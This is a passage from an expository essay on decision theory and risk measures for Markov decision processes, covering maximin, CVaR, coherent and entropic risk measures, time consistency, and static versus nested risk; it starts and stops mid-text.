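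Milnor's theorem also does not support judging policies by their literal worst-case returns in an MDP with known transition probabilities. The theorem relies on a symmetry axiom, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a version of symmetry "obviously absurd" for someone who has probabilities for the states, because swapping a likely state with an unlikely one then matters.

### Several plausible probabilities

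Most decisions fall between complete ignorance and known odds. Daniel Ellsberg popularized an example with two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is that colour. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that the probability is below one half, and preferring it for a bet on black implies that it is above one half.

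Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give axioms that allow this preference. Like expected utility theory, their axioms require a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better in every state, but they differ from that theory in two ways.

The independence axiom of expected utility theory says that a person who prefers option f to option g must also prefer a mixture of f and any third option h to the same mixture of g and h. A mixture could be, for example, a coin toss that decides between f and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same value in every state, and call the weaker axiom certainty-independence. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

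The urn shows why both changes are needed. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. This mixture is a hedge, which uncertainty aversion allows a person to value but full independence does not. Bets on red and black are equally good, so full independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed with a bet on black. But only the mixture of red with black removes the doubt about the odds.

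Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each option f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The person calculates the option's expected utility under each distribution in C and takes the lowest result. Suppose C contains every probability of red between 30% and 70%, and utility equals money. A bet on red and a bet on black are then each worth $30, because the lowest probability of either color is 30%. A bet on the known urn is worth $50.

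Milnor's convexity axiom and Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion express the same preference for hedging, and in both theorems it leads to a minimum. But Gilboa and Schmeidler take the minimum over a set of beliefs, C, rather than over outcomes. Someone with these preferences follows expected utility theory when the odds are known. They judge a choice by its worst outcome only if C contains distributions that make that outcome certain, which corresponds to having no idea of the odds. The axioms do not determine how large C should be, since the theorem derives C from the person's own choices.

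The theorem therefore supports pessimism about which model is correct, as in robust MDPs, rather than pessimism about how chance events turn out. *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2012) also defines hedging for lotteries with known odds, and derives a more general minimum rule that covers both an aversion to unknown probabilities and an attraction to certainty when the odds are known.

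### Coherent measures of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, approach the problem from finance, where a regulator has to decide how much capital a bank should hold against a position. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, define the risk ρ(X) of a position with return X as the smallest sum that would make the position acceptable if the bank added it. A larger ρ means more risk, so the signs are the reverse of those for VaR and CVaR in the earlier examples. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

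- **Monotonicity.** If X is at least as high as Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain sum m reduces the risk by m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying the position by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- **Subadditivity.** Combining positions creates no extra risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR fails the last of these. Take two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 8% and otherwise returns 0. At the 10% level, each loan has a VaR of 0, because the chance of a loss is below 10%. The chance of at least one loss is about 15%, so the pair has a VaR of −100. Under VaR, the loans need no capital separately but 100 together, and a bank could reduce its requirement by splitting itself in two. Under 10% CVaR, the loans need 80 each and about 106 together, so diversification lowers the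 requirement. Under the worst-case return, they need 100 each and 200 together. The worst-case return is coherent, but it does not account for how unlikely both loans are to fail at once.

Artzner and colleagues' main theorem is that every coherent measure has the form

ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[−X],

where 𝒬 is a set of probability distributions over the scenarios. In other words, every coherent measure is a worst expected loss. This holds as it stands for a finite number of scenarios, and Föllmer and Knispel give the continuity conditions that infinite cases need.

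A worst expected loss is coherent. The expected loss under a single distribution satisfies all four axioms, with equality for subadditivity. When we combine two positions, the same distribution applies to both, so the worst expected loss of the pair cannot exceed the sum of the two separate worst cases. The converse, that every coherent measure is a worst expected loss, has a geometric proof. The axioms make the acceptable positions a convex cone, and flat boundaries around the cone separate them from the unacceptable ones. Each boundary assigns a weight to every scenario. Monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative, and translation invariance ensures that the weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution.

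The size of 𝒬 determines how pessimistic the measure is. An example is a return of 50 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.3 and −100 with probability 0.1. In the table, higher scores are again better.

| Distributions in the set | Lowest expected return | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stated one | 20 | Mean |
| No outcome more than twice as likely as stated | −10 | 50% CVaR |
| No outcome more than five times as likely | −50 | 20% CVaR |
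| Every distribution over the three outcomes | −100 | Worst-case return |

For the 50% CVaR, the least favourable distribution doubles the probability of −100 to 0.2 and that of 0 to 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the return of 50. The expected return is then 0.2 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −10. For the worst-case return, the set includes the distribution that makes −100 certain. No coherent measure can be more pessimistic, because the return is never below its minimum and so, by monotonicity, the position cannot be riskier than receiving that minimum for certain.

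CVaR and the worst-case return are therefore the same kind of measure, but the worst-case return uses a larger set. The mean belongs to the same family, so the theorem gives only limited support to the worst-case assumption. The axioms exclude VaR, and they exclude variance because it can count a position as riskier than another that pays less in every scenario, but they do not determine how far below the mean a measure should go.

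A further requirement narrows the family but doesn't settle that question. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, considers measures that are elicitable, meaning they minimize the average of some error score, so a program can estimate them from data by regression. The only coherent measures with this property are the expectiles that run from the mean to the worst case, and someone still has to choose among them. An expectile is the value at which the average shortfall below it, times a weight τ, equals the average excess above it, times 1 − τ. For the return in the table, the expectile is the mean of 20 at τ = 0.5 and about −33 at τ = 0.9, and it approaches −100 as τ approaches 1.

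The axioms also suit some problems better than others. Subadditivity concerns the risk of two positions added together, which is clear for a bank's investments but has no obvious meaning when a doctor chooses between two operations, because a patient cannot be given half of each. Positive homogeneity is doubtful even for banks, since a position ten times as large can be more than ten times as hard to sell in a crisis. Föllmer and Knispel describe the broader class of convex measures, which need not be positively homogeneous. A convex measure, such as the entropic measure, subtracts a penalty from the expected loss under each distribution before taking the maximum, so that less credible distributions count for less.

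The distributions in 𝒬 need not be anyone's beliefs, as CVaR's altered probabilities showed. Shen and colleagues distinguish aversion to bad luck from doubt about the model. In their example, a manager has plenty of data on property insurance but little on a new stock. The manager can reasonably treat two insurance positions with the same estimated distribution as equally risky, but not an insurance position and the stock, because the stock's estimated distribution may be wrong. Applying CVaR under each plausible model and taking the worst result guards against both bad luck and a wrong model.

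### Tiny chances of disaster

Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that under maximin, remote dangers would determine how a person lives. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers. The local job is tedious and badly paid. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however safe the flight or attractive the job. Harsanyi writes that the same reasoning would stop people from ever crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

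He attributes the fault to a failure of continuity, arguing that it is irrational to let a very unlikely event decide everything regardless of its probability. Milnor's continuity axiom does not prevent this, because it concerns small changes in payoffs rather than in probabilities.

Harsanyi's examples exaggerate how cautious maximin is. He assumes that the person has no chance of dying in New York. In reality people die suddenly in both cities, so both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. Similarly, someone who stays at home to avoid the traffic can die in a fire, so maximin does not forbid crossing the street. But it also gives no reason to look both ways first, which is about as bad as forbidding people to cross.

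A more promising reply is to replace the minimum with the lower tail. Suppose the local job has a value of 0, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. The expected value favours Chicago if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000, and the 10% CVaR favours it below about 1 in 100,000. Someone who uses CVaR therefore requires a crash risk ten times lower, but will still take an ordinary airline flight. This answers Harsanyi but gives up the premise about rates of exchange, because CVaR trades off a disaster's severity against its probability as the mean does, with the probability multiplied by 1/α, as long as the disaster fills only part of the tail.

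Another reply is that maximin applies only when there are no probabilities to use. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He argues that they have no basis for assigning probabilities and should use maximin. Harsanyi, reviewing the book, answers that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose someone must choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. They act as if the candidate's chances were above 50% if they choose the first bet, and below 50% if they choose the second. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so.

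This is not enough to establish Harsanyi's conclusion. Suppose a third bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. A person who prefers the coin bet to each of the election bets is acting as if the candidate's chance of winning and chance of losing were both below 50%, which is inconsistent with any single probability of winning. Harsanyi's postulates of rationality rule this out because they require a preference between two options to hold after both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow it because they require this only when the third option's value is certain. The hedging example gives a reason to accept the weaker requirement, but not to act as if the worst outcome were certain when there is some evidence about the odds.

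Rawls later defended maximin as "a macro not a micro principle", which should govern the basic structure of a society rather than, say, a doctor's choice of which patient to treat. Harsanyi replies that his medical examples work equally well for allocating resources among hundreds of thousands of patients. Rawls's defence also does not cover personal choices such as the one between the two jobs. Harsanyi does accept maximin as a convenient approximation in areas such as optimal taxation theory, where it often gives results close to those of expected utility and requires less information.

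### Outcomes above the minimum

Maximin ranks options only by their lowest payoff. It therefore ranks (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equally, although the second option is better in one state and worse in none. Most decision theorists accept a dominance principle that is stronger than Milnor's and requires a preference for the second option.

Leximin refines the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum payoff. When the lowest payoffs are tied, it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on. Maskin gives axioms that only leximin satisfies. But splitting a state in two can reverse leximin's ranking, even though each option's payoff is the same in both parts. With two states, leximin prefers payoffs of (1, 5) to (3, 1), because the lowest payoffs are equal and 5 is higher than 3. Splitting the first state gives (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1), and leximin now prefers the second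 option because its second-lowest payoff is 3 rather than 1.

Gustafsson proves that no rule can avoid every such problem, because the stronger dominance principle is inconsistent with the combination of symmetry, transitivity, indifference to splitting states and indifference to adding options. The proof uses the same steps as that of Milnor's theorem to show that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 2, 2), which is as good as (2, 2, 1), whereas dominance requires (2, 2, 1) to be better than (2, 1, 1). Gustafsson concludes that any plausible rule must depend on how we divide the states. A supporter of maximin can instead keep the indifference to splitting and accept that some improvements do not make an option better.

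With infinitely many states, maximin can even allow a choice that is worse than another in every state. Mosquera and colleagues give an example in which a state ω can be any whole number, positive or negative, and action a has payoff arctan(a − ω). Action 2 has a higher payoff than action 1 in every state. But as ω grows, both payoffs approach the same lower bound of −π/2 without reaching it, so maximin ranks the two actions equally. Mosquera and colleagues defend this result by distinguishing rational choice, where the aim is to find the best action, from cautious choice, where the aim is to avoid disaster. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not justify picking action 1, because action 2 would bring no disaster that action 1 avoids.

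CVaR has a milder form of the same fault, because it ignores everything above the tail. Two plans with the same worst 10% get the same score even if one returns ten times as much in all other cases. Giving the mean some weight, as Théate and Ernst do, corrects this, and a weighted average of the mean and CVaR is still coherent.

### The list of possible outcomes

Although splitting a state does not affect maximin, adding a new one can. Suppose a reservoir operator has two plans. The first pays 3 in a severe drought and 10 in a normal year, and the second pays 4 and 5. Maximin favours the second because it pays more in a drought. If an earthquake that destroys the dam is added as a third state, with a payoff of 0 under either plan, both plans have a minimum of 0. Maximin then no longer favours the second plan, even though the earthquake affects both equally. This violates one of Maskin's axioms,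 which requires that states in which all options are equivalent do not affect the choice, and which leximin satisfies.

The result is worse if the two plans' payoffs in the earthquake differ slightly. With payoffs of 0.1 for the first plan and 0 for the second, maximin favours the first plan, and the payoffs in the drought don't affect the choice. Whether the operator prepares for the drought therefore depends on whether someone listed the earthquake as a possible outcome.

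A defender can answer that every method depends on a good list of scenarios, and that leaving out a possible disaster also distorts an average. But adding an outcome with a probability of one in a billion hardly changes an average unless the outcome is enormous, whereas it can completely determine the minimum. The defender can sensibly exclude scenarios that are too improbable to matter, but this requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, and the threshold for exclusion then determines much of what the rule was supposed to determine.

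### Weighting outcomes by rank

Other rules give the worst outcomes extra weight, but not all the weight. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes one for choices without probabilities. The rule sorts an option's payoffs from lowest to highest, multiplies them by fixed weights that add up to 1, and sums the results. Equal weights give the Laplace rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives maximin.

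The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a similar idea for choices with probabilities in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ, the value of the option is

u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

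The function r rises from 0 to 1 and gives the weight a person puts on a chance p of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is less than p, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for less than half of the improvement.

The earlier return of 50, 0 or −100 has a 0.9 chance of being at least 0 and a 0.6 chance of being 50. If utility equals the return and r(p) = p², the value is −100 + 0.81 × 100 + 0.36 × 50 = −1, compared with a mean of 20. With r(p) = p¹⁰, the value is about −65. As the exponent grows, r(p) approaches zero for every probability below 1 and the value approaches −100, so maximin is the limit of the theory. CVaR also fits the formula. For the 50% tail, r is zero up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1, which gives −100 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = −10, as before.

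The formula makes Harsanyi's complaint precise. For maximin, r(p) is 0 for every p below 1 and jumps to 1 at p = 1, so the choice depends only on whether the flight is certain to be safe. Any continuous r avoids this jump. With r(p) = p² and the values used earlier, the New Yorker takes the job in Chicago if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 20,000.

An expected-utility theorist can object that Buchak's risk function r is unnecessary, because a person who dreads a disaster can give it a very low utility. Harsanyi holds that utilities already express how much importance people attach to their various goals. Buchak answers that how much a person values each outcome is separate from how they weigh the guaranteed minimum against the chance of more. Someone might value a second $50 as much as the first and still prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under expected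 utility theory, they would have this preference only if the second $50 were worth less to them than the first.

Buchak allows such preferences by giving up the independence axiom even when the probabilities are known, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom in that case. Many decision theorists think that allowing these preferences does not justify giving up the axiom, largely because people who violate it can make a plan and then prefer to abandon the plan halfway through.

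## Theorems on worst-case judgement when decisions follow one another

Someone who chooses a policy using VaR, CVaR or most other measures of risk may later want to abandon it when judging by the same measure. The mean and the literal worst case avoid this inconsistency, which is a reason to use the literal worst case that does not apply to single choices. The inconsistency also helps explain why policies based on the lower tail are harder to compute.

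### Solving a problem from the end

Dynamic programming starts with the last decision and works back to the first. Suppose a reservoir operator has one decision left before a final season, when the return will be 0 if the reservoir is low, 10 if it is at a medium level and 12 if it is full. Releasing water earns 5 now and leads to a medium level with probability 0.9 and a low level otherwise. Holding the water earns 2 now and leads to a medium level with probability 0.9 and a full reservoir otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 13.1 for releasing and 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12) = 11.18 for holding. The operator should release, and 13.1 becomes the value of the current state. The operator can then use that value to evaluate the decision one season earlier in the same way.

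In general, the value V of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′, P gives their probabilities, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor.

The backward method works because the average over all runs equals the average from each next state, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. Raising the average from one state therefore never lowers the overall average, whatever happens in the other states, so we can look for the best action in each state separately. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the method calculates only 400 action values instead of comparing 2^200 deterministic policies.

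If the process has no last step, one can start from arbitrary values and apply the formula repeatedly. Grand-Clément gives the standard proof that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, needs no randomization and is optimal from every starting state.

The worst-case version replaces the average over next states with a minimum:

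V(s) = max over actions a of min over possible s′ of [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

When the reward does not depend on the next state, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted lowest value among the possible next states. Releasing water is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 and holding it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the cautious operator holds it.

This is correct because the minimum of several minima is the overall minimum. If the possible returns are 4 and 9 from one next state and 6 and 7 from another, the separate minima are 4 and 6, and the overall minimum is 4. Raising the minimum from one state cannot lower the overall minimum, so the operator can again treat each state separately. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, include the same rule, stated for costs, among the one-step risk measures that suit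 the backward method. They add that work on risk measures rarely uses it because it is very conservative.

The worst-case formula uses only a list of the possible next states, not their probabilities. As in single choices, though, adding one very unlikely state to the list can change the answer completely.

### Plans that people want to abandon

Ruszczyński and Zhang define time consistency by comparing two plans that cost the same today. If the first plan is no riskier than the second from tomorrow on, in every situation that could arise tomorrow, a time-consistent measure must also rate it as no riskier today.

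CVaR violates this condition. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and then chooses between a second coin toss and a fixed payment:

| | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|
| Second toss | −10 or 10 | 10 or 30 |
| Fixed payment | −9 | 11 |

Before the first toss, the plan of always tossing again gives −10, 10, 10 or 30 with equal probability. Its 50% CVaR is the average of −10 and 10, which is 0. The plan of always taking the payment gives −9 or 11, so its 50% CVaR is −9. The person therefore plans to toss again. But once the first coin has landed, the person will prefer the payment either way, because it is worth −9 after tails and 11 after heads, while the second toss has a CVaR of −10 after tails and 10 after heads.

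The reversal happens because the lower half of the distribution changes after the first toss. Before the toss, the runs that begin with tails make up the lower half, so winning 10 after tails counts as much as losing 10. Once the coin has landed tails, only the loss is in the lower half of the remaining outcomes.

Neither the mean nor the worst-case return produces the reversal. Tossing again has the higher mean at the start and after either result. The fixed payments always have the higher worst-case return, which is −9 rather than −10 before the first toss and higher by 1 after either result.

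### The measures that remain

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove which measures never cause such reversals. They keep monotonicity and translation invariance from the axioms of coherence, and require that a certain return of zero have no risk. They then add three conditions:

- The risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the return.
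- The measure is time consistent, in the sense that today's risk stays the same if we replace the uncertain return with its risk-adjusted value at a later date.
- Every possible loss counts. If a position has any chance of losing something and otherwise pays nothing, its risk is above zero.

In a setting where new chance events occur at every step, a measure satisfies all of these conditions exactly when it is entropic, which means that it has the form

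ρ(X) = (1/θ) ln E[e^(−θX)].

Here X is the return and θ is the strength of risk aversion. (Kupper and Schachermayer write γ for θ.) A negative θ describes someone who seeks risk. The formula becomes the negative of the mean return at θ = 0 and the negative of the worst-case return at θ = ∞. Only these last two cases are coherent.

The table applies the entropic measure to the protected and unprotected plans, with the sign changed so that higher scores are better.

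| θ | Protected plan | Unprotected plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 18.7 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | −64.0 | −77.0 |
| 1 | −105.4 | −97.7 |
| ∞ (worst case) | −110 | −100 |

Protection scores higher when θ is between about 0.007 and 0.23. As with CVaR, both extremes favor going without it.

The entropic measure is time consistent because it is based on an ordinary mean, E[e^(−θX)]. We can calculate this mean from the means at a later step, and the logarithm only converts the result back into units of return.

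The harder part of the theorem is showing that no other risk measure meets its conditions. Kupper and Schachermayer's proof shows that a person's attitude to one small bet determines their attitude to every gamble. The bet wins or loses a small sum ε with equal probability, and the person receives just enough compensation to bring its risk to zero. Someone who goes by the mean needs no compensation, while someone who goes by the worst case needs the full ε. If the person plays many such bets in a row, each with its compensation, time consistency implies that starting with a sum w and playing until some stopping rule applies is exactly as good as keeping w.

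These small bets can imitate any larger gamble. To imitate one that pays 0 or 100, the person starts with w and plays until the running total is close to 0 or 100. With the right w, the two endings have the same probabilities as the gamble's two payoffs. Since the measure depends only on the distribution, the gamble is as good as w for certain. If the compensation is zero, a person who starts with 30 has a 30% chance of reaching 100 before 0, so w is the mean. If the compensation is ε, the total never falls, so the person can finish near 0 only by starting there, and w is the worst case. Compensations in between give the entropic measure. Gambles with more outcomes need a branching series of these steps, and the result becomes exact as ε shrinks.

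Coherence rules out the cases between the mean and the worst case because it requires that doubling the stakes double the risk. Under the entropic formula, the risk of 2X at θ is twice the risk of X at 2θ, so the measure is coherent only if θ and 2θ always give the same risk. This happens only when θ is zero (the mean) or infinity (the worst case). With a discount factor of 0.9, the backward method also has to multiply θ by 0.9 at each later step, so the same person becomes less averse to risk as the run goes on. The mean and the worst case need no such adjustment.

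### How far the theorem supports the worst case

Someone who wants a coherent, time-consistent measure that depends only on the distribution of returns, and who wants more caution than the mean provides, has to use the literal worst case. When the probabilities are known, this is a better argument for the worst case than any the axioms for single choices provided. But it supports only the literal reading of "the worst returns". Kupper and Schachermayer point out that neither VaR nor CVaR is time consistent. The theorem also rules out a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, which is close to what Théate and Ernst use, and even a weighted sum of the mean and the literal worst case.

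The mean also passes every test, so the theorem doesn't show that the worst case is better. People who doubt positive homogeneity can choose a moderate θ, and so remain sensitive to probabilities without ever reversing their plans. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use a backward equation of this kind for undiscounted tasks that eventually end. They warn that a high θ can make the value infinitely bad. Suppose a task costs 1 per step and has a 10% chance of ending after each step. The average cost is 10, but the entropic cost is infinite for any θ of about 0.105 or more. The worst-case cost is also infinite, because there is no limit to how long the task can last.

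A second theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer excludes the worst case. It replaces translation invariance with the requirement that the score improve whenever some outcomes improve and none get worse. The worst case violates this requirement because it does not change when only outcomes above the minimum improve. With some continuity conditions, the only measures left are those of expected utility theory, which apply an increasing function u to the return, take the mean, and convert the result back into a sure return.

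In a sequential problem, a plan can have the best worst-case return and still include a bad later decision. Suppose a coin is tossed. Tails brings a loss of 10, and heads brings a choice between receiving 0 and receiving 5. A plan to take 0 after heads has the same worst-case return as a plan to take 5, so both count as best at the start. Once the coin lands heads, though, taking 0 is a mistake. Time consistency guarantees that good later decisions never make a plan worse when judged from the start, but it doesn't guarantee that every plan with the best worst-case return includes them. Working backwards avoids the mistake because it picks the best action in every state. A program that searches whole policies for the highest worst-case return could still select the plan that takes 0.

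### Actions that depend on what did not happen

Damien Ernst, whose later paper with Théate assumes that risk lies in the worst returns, had already studied the conflict between risk limits and the backward method in 2008. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, give an example with two decisions. The agent's first action leads to one of two states, which we can call left and right. One action leads left with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.2. In each state the agent then acts boldly or carefully and receives −1, +1 or +10:

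| State and action | −1 | +1 | +10 | Mean | Chance of a positive return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, bold | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Left, careful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Right, bold | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Right, careful | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 60% |

The goal is the highest mean return, subject to at least a 50% chance of a positive return. This requirement is a chance constraint, because it limits the probability of falling below a set floor. Without it, the backward method gives a policy that takes the bold action in both states and has a mean return of 2.08, but only a 28% chance of a positive return. The policies below all start with the action that leads left with probability 0.2.

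| Policy | In the left state | In the right state | Mean | Chance of a positive return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic | Bold | Careful | 1.12 | 52% |
| Best randomized | Careful | Bold with probability 5/12 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 50% required in each state, randomized | Bold with probability 1/4 | Bold with probability 1/3 | 1.29 | 50% |
| 50% required in each state, deterministic | Careful | Careful | 0.92 | 60% |

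Acting carefully in both states gives a 60% chance of a positive return, and the constraint allows bold actions to lower this by at most 10 percentage points. Acting boldly in the right state lowers it by 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, so a deterministic policy cannot be bold there. Acting boldly in the left state lowers it by only 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, so the best deterministic policy is bold there. A randomized policy can do better by acting boldly in the right state some of the time. This raises the mean more for each point lost, because boldness in the right state adds 1.2 to the mean for a loss of 30 points, compared with 1.0 for a loss of 40 points in the left state.

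The best action in the left state depends on how likely the agent was to end up there. If the first action had led left with a probability above 25%, boldness in the left state would have lost more than 10 points and the deterministic agent would have had to be careful, even though the choices, rewards and probabilities from that state onwards would be the same. The backward method cannot find this policy because it fixes the action in the left state before the probability of getting there is determined.

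Maximizing the chance of a positive return would avoid this problem, since a better chance in either state raises the overall chance. The problem comes from limiting one quantity while maximizing another. Defourny and colleagues conclude that the backward method suits only a small class of objectives, mainly those of expected utility theory. The worst-case return would also be easy to compute here, but it would not help choose between policies, because every action can end in −1.

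Defourny and colleagues find it paradoxical that an agent who knows it is in the left state should still take the right state into account. They suggest imposing the limit in each state, as in the last two rows of the table. This lowers the mean only slightly with randomization, from 1.32 to 1.29, but more without it, from 1.12 to 0.92.

### Keeping to the plan made at the start

One reply to the paradox is that the agent should measure risk once, on the whole run, and then keep to its plan, an approach called static risk. It makes most sense when the same policy will run many times. If a hospital treats thousands of patients and wants to limit the share who do badly, other patients experience the branches that one patient does not, so a doctor treating a patient in the left state has a reason to consider those in the right state. The reply is less convincing for a single run, where nobody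 experiences the other branch.

Static CVaR still allows a backward solution if the agent remembers enough about the past. The key is another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[shortfall of the return below z] }.

For a fixed threshold z, the agent only has to minimize an average shortfall, and the backward method can handle averages. In the coin example, the right threshold is 10. After tails, the second toss has an average shortfall of (20 + 0)/2 = 10 and the fixed payment has one of 19, so the person tosses again as planned. After heads, neither option falls short. The average shortfall over both cases is 5, and the formula gives 10 − 5/0.5 = 0, as before. Committing to the plan means keeping the threshold chosen at the start, whereas a person who recalculated after tails would lower it and take the payment.

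The shortfall depends on the total return, so the agent must know how much it has already received. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott introduced an approach for CVaR that adds the cost or reward accumulated so far to the state, which Chávez and Li (2026) describe in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*. At each step the agent incurs the change in the shortfall function caused by the latest cost, and these changes add up to the final value. One solves this enlarged problem backwards for each threshold and then picks the best threshold. Chávez and Li prove that the resulting policy needs no randomization and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost.

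The accumulated total can take a great many values, even in a small MDP, so many researchers preferred to track the risk level instead, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the current size of the tail. For a fixed policy, static CVaR is a weighted average of the CVaRs from each next state, each with its own tail size. An imaginary opponent chooses the weights, and with them the tail sizes, to make the result as bad as possible.

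*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the risk-level method can fail when the agent also chooses the policy. In the paper's example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state it always receives 10. In the first it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With a 50% tail, the gamble has a CVaR of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0, which is the best any policy can achieve, but the risk-level method reports 4.

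The error arises because the method reverses the order of the choices. The agent must choose its action first, and the opponent can then put 40% of the weight on the first state to lower the value of the gamble, or all of it to lower the value of the certain payment. The risk-level method in effect lets the agent choose after seeing the weights, so the opponent has to put 60% on the first state, where both actions give 4. A finer calculation doesn't help, because rounding doesn't cause the error. Several papers had claimed or assumed that the method finds optimal policies, and researchers had applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

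Hau and colleagues also examine entropic value at risk, a coherent measure built from the entropic risk measure. A published decomposition of it gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version works for a fixed policy but still fails when the agent is choosing the policy. A similar decomposition does work for VaR, because the tail sizes enter through a maximum and two maximizations can be done in either order. These failures do not affect methods that track the accumulated reward.

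### Measuring risk again at every step

The other reply, called nested risk, is to give up the static measure and apply a risk measure at each step to the value of what follows. Ruszczyński and Zhang state that, under basic conditions, every time-consistent measure must have this form. For CVaR, the agent replaces the average in the backward formula with the average of the worst share of next-state values. Its plans are then consistent, and an optimal policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps remaining.

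Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem does not apply to nested CVaR, because nested CVaR does not depend only on the distribution of returns. In the coin example, tossing again after either result gives −10, 10, 10 or 30 with equal probability. If a single draw chose among these four returns, the 50% CVaR would be 0. With two tosses, the nested measure first gives −10 after tails and 10 after heads, and then takes the worse half of these, which is −10. The return has the same distribution in both cases, but the score depends on when the agent learns the results. A nested 10% CVaR is therefore not the average of the worst tenth of runs, and quoting it as a forecast of bad results is misleading.

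Nested risk measures also compound caution over successive steps. Suppose the unprotected plan, which returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, is repeated twenty times independently. The mean total is 520. The static 10% CVaR is about 160, because even the worst tenth of runs contain only four or five losses on average. The nested 10% CVaR is −2,000, because the loss has the same probability as the tail and is therefore treated as certain at every step. This equals the worst possible total, which has a probability of 10^−20.

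In terms of Grand-Clément's altered probabilities, static CVaR allows one factor of ten for the whole run, while nested CVaR allows one at every step. Over twenty steps these multiply to 10^20, just enough to make twenty disasters certain. An agent using nested CVaR in a long problem may therefore end up close to the worst-case criterion, even if the designer chose CVaR to avoid it. A larger tail at each step would reduce the effect, but no single per-step tail size reproduces a given static tail in every problem.

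Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a milder version of the worst-case rule that averages the worst result among N random draws of the next state. With N = 2, the chance of at least one disaster in two draws is 19% for a single use of the unprotected plan, so its score is 0.81 × 40 − 0.19 × 100 = 13.4. The protected plan scores about 17.4. Unlike the literal minimum, this score depends on how likely a disaster is, and the rule is still time consistent when applied at every step.

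### When the probabilities are unknown

The results so far assume that the agent knows the probabilities. In a robust MDP, the backward method works if one can find the worst plausible model one state at a time, which depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

Grand-Clément calls a set rectangular if it allows every combination of plausible probabilities for the individual states. The model that is worst for one state then places no limits on the model for another, and the value of a state is

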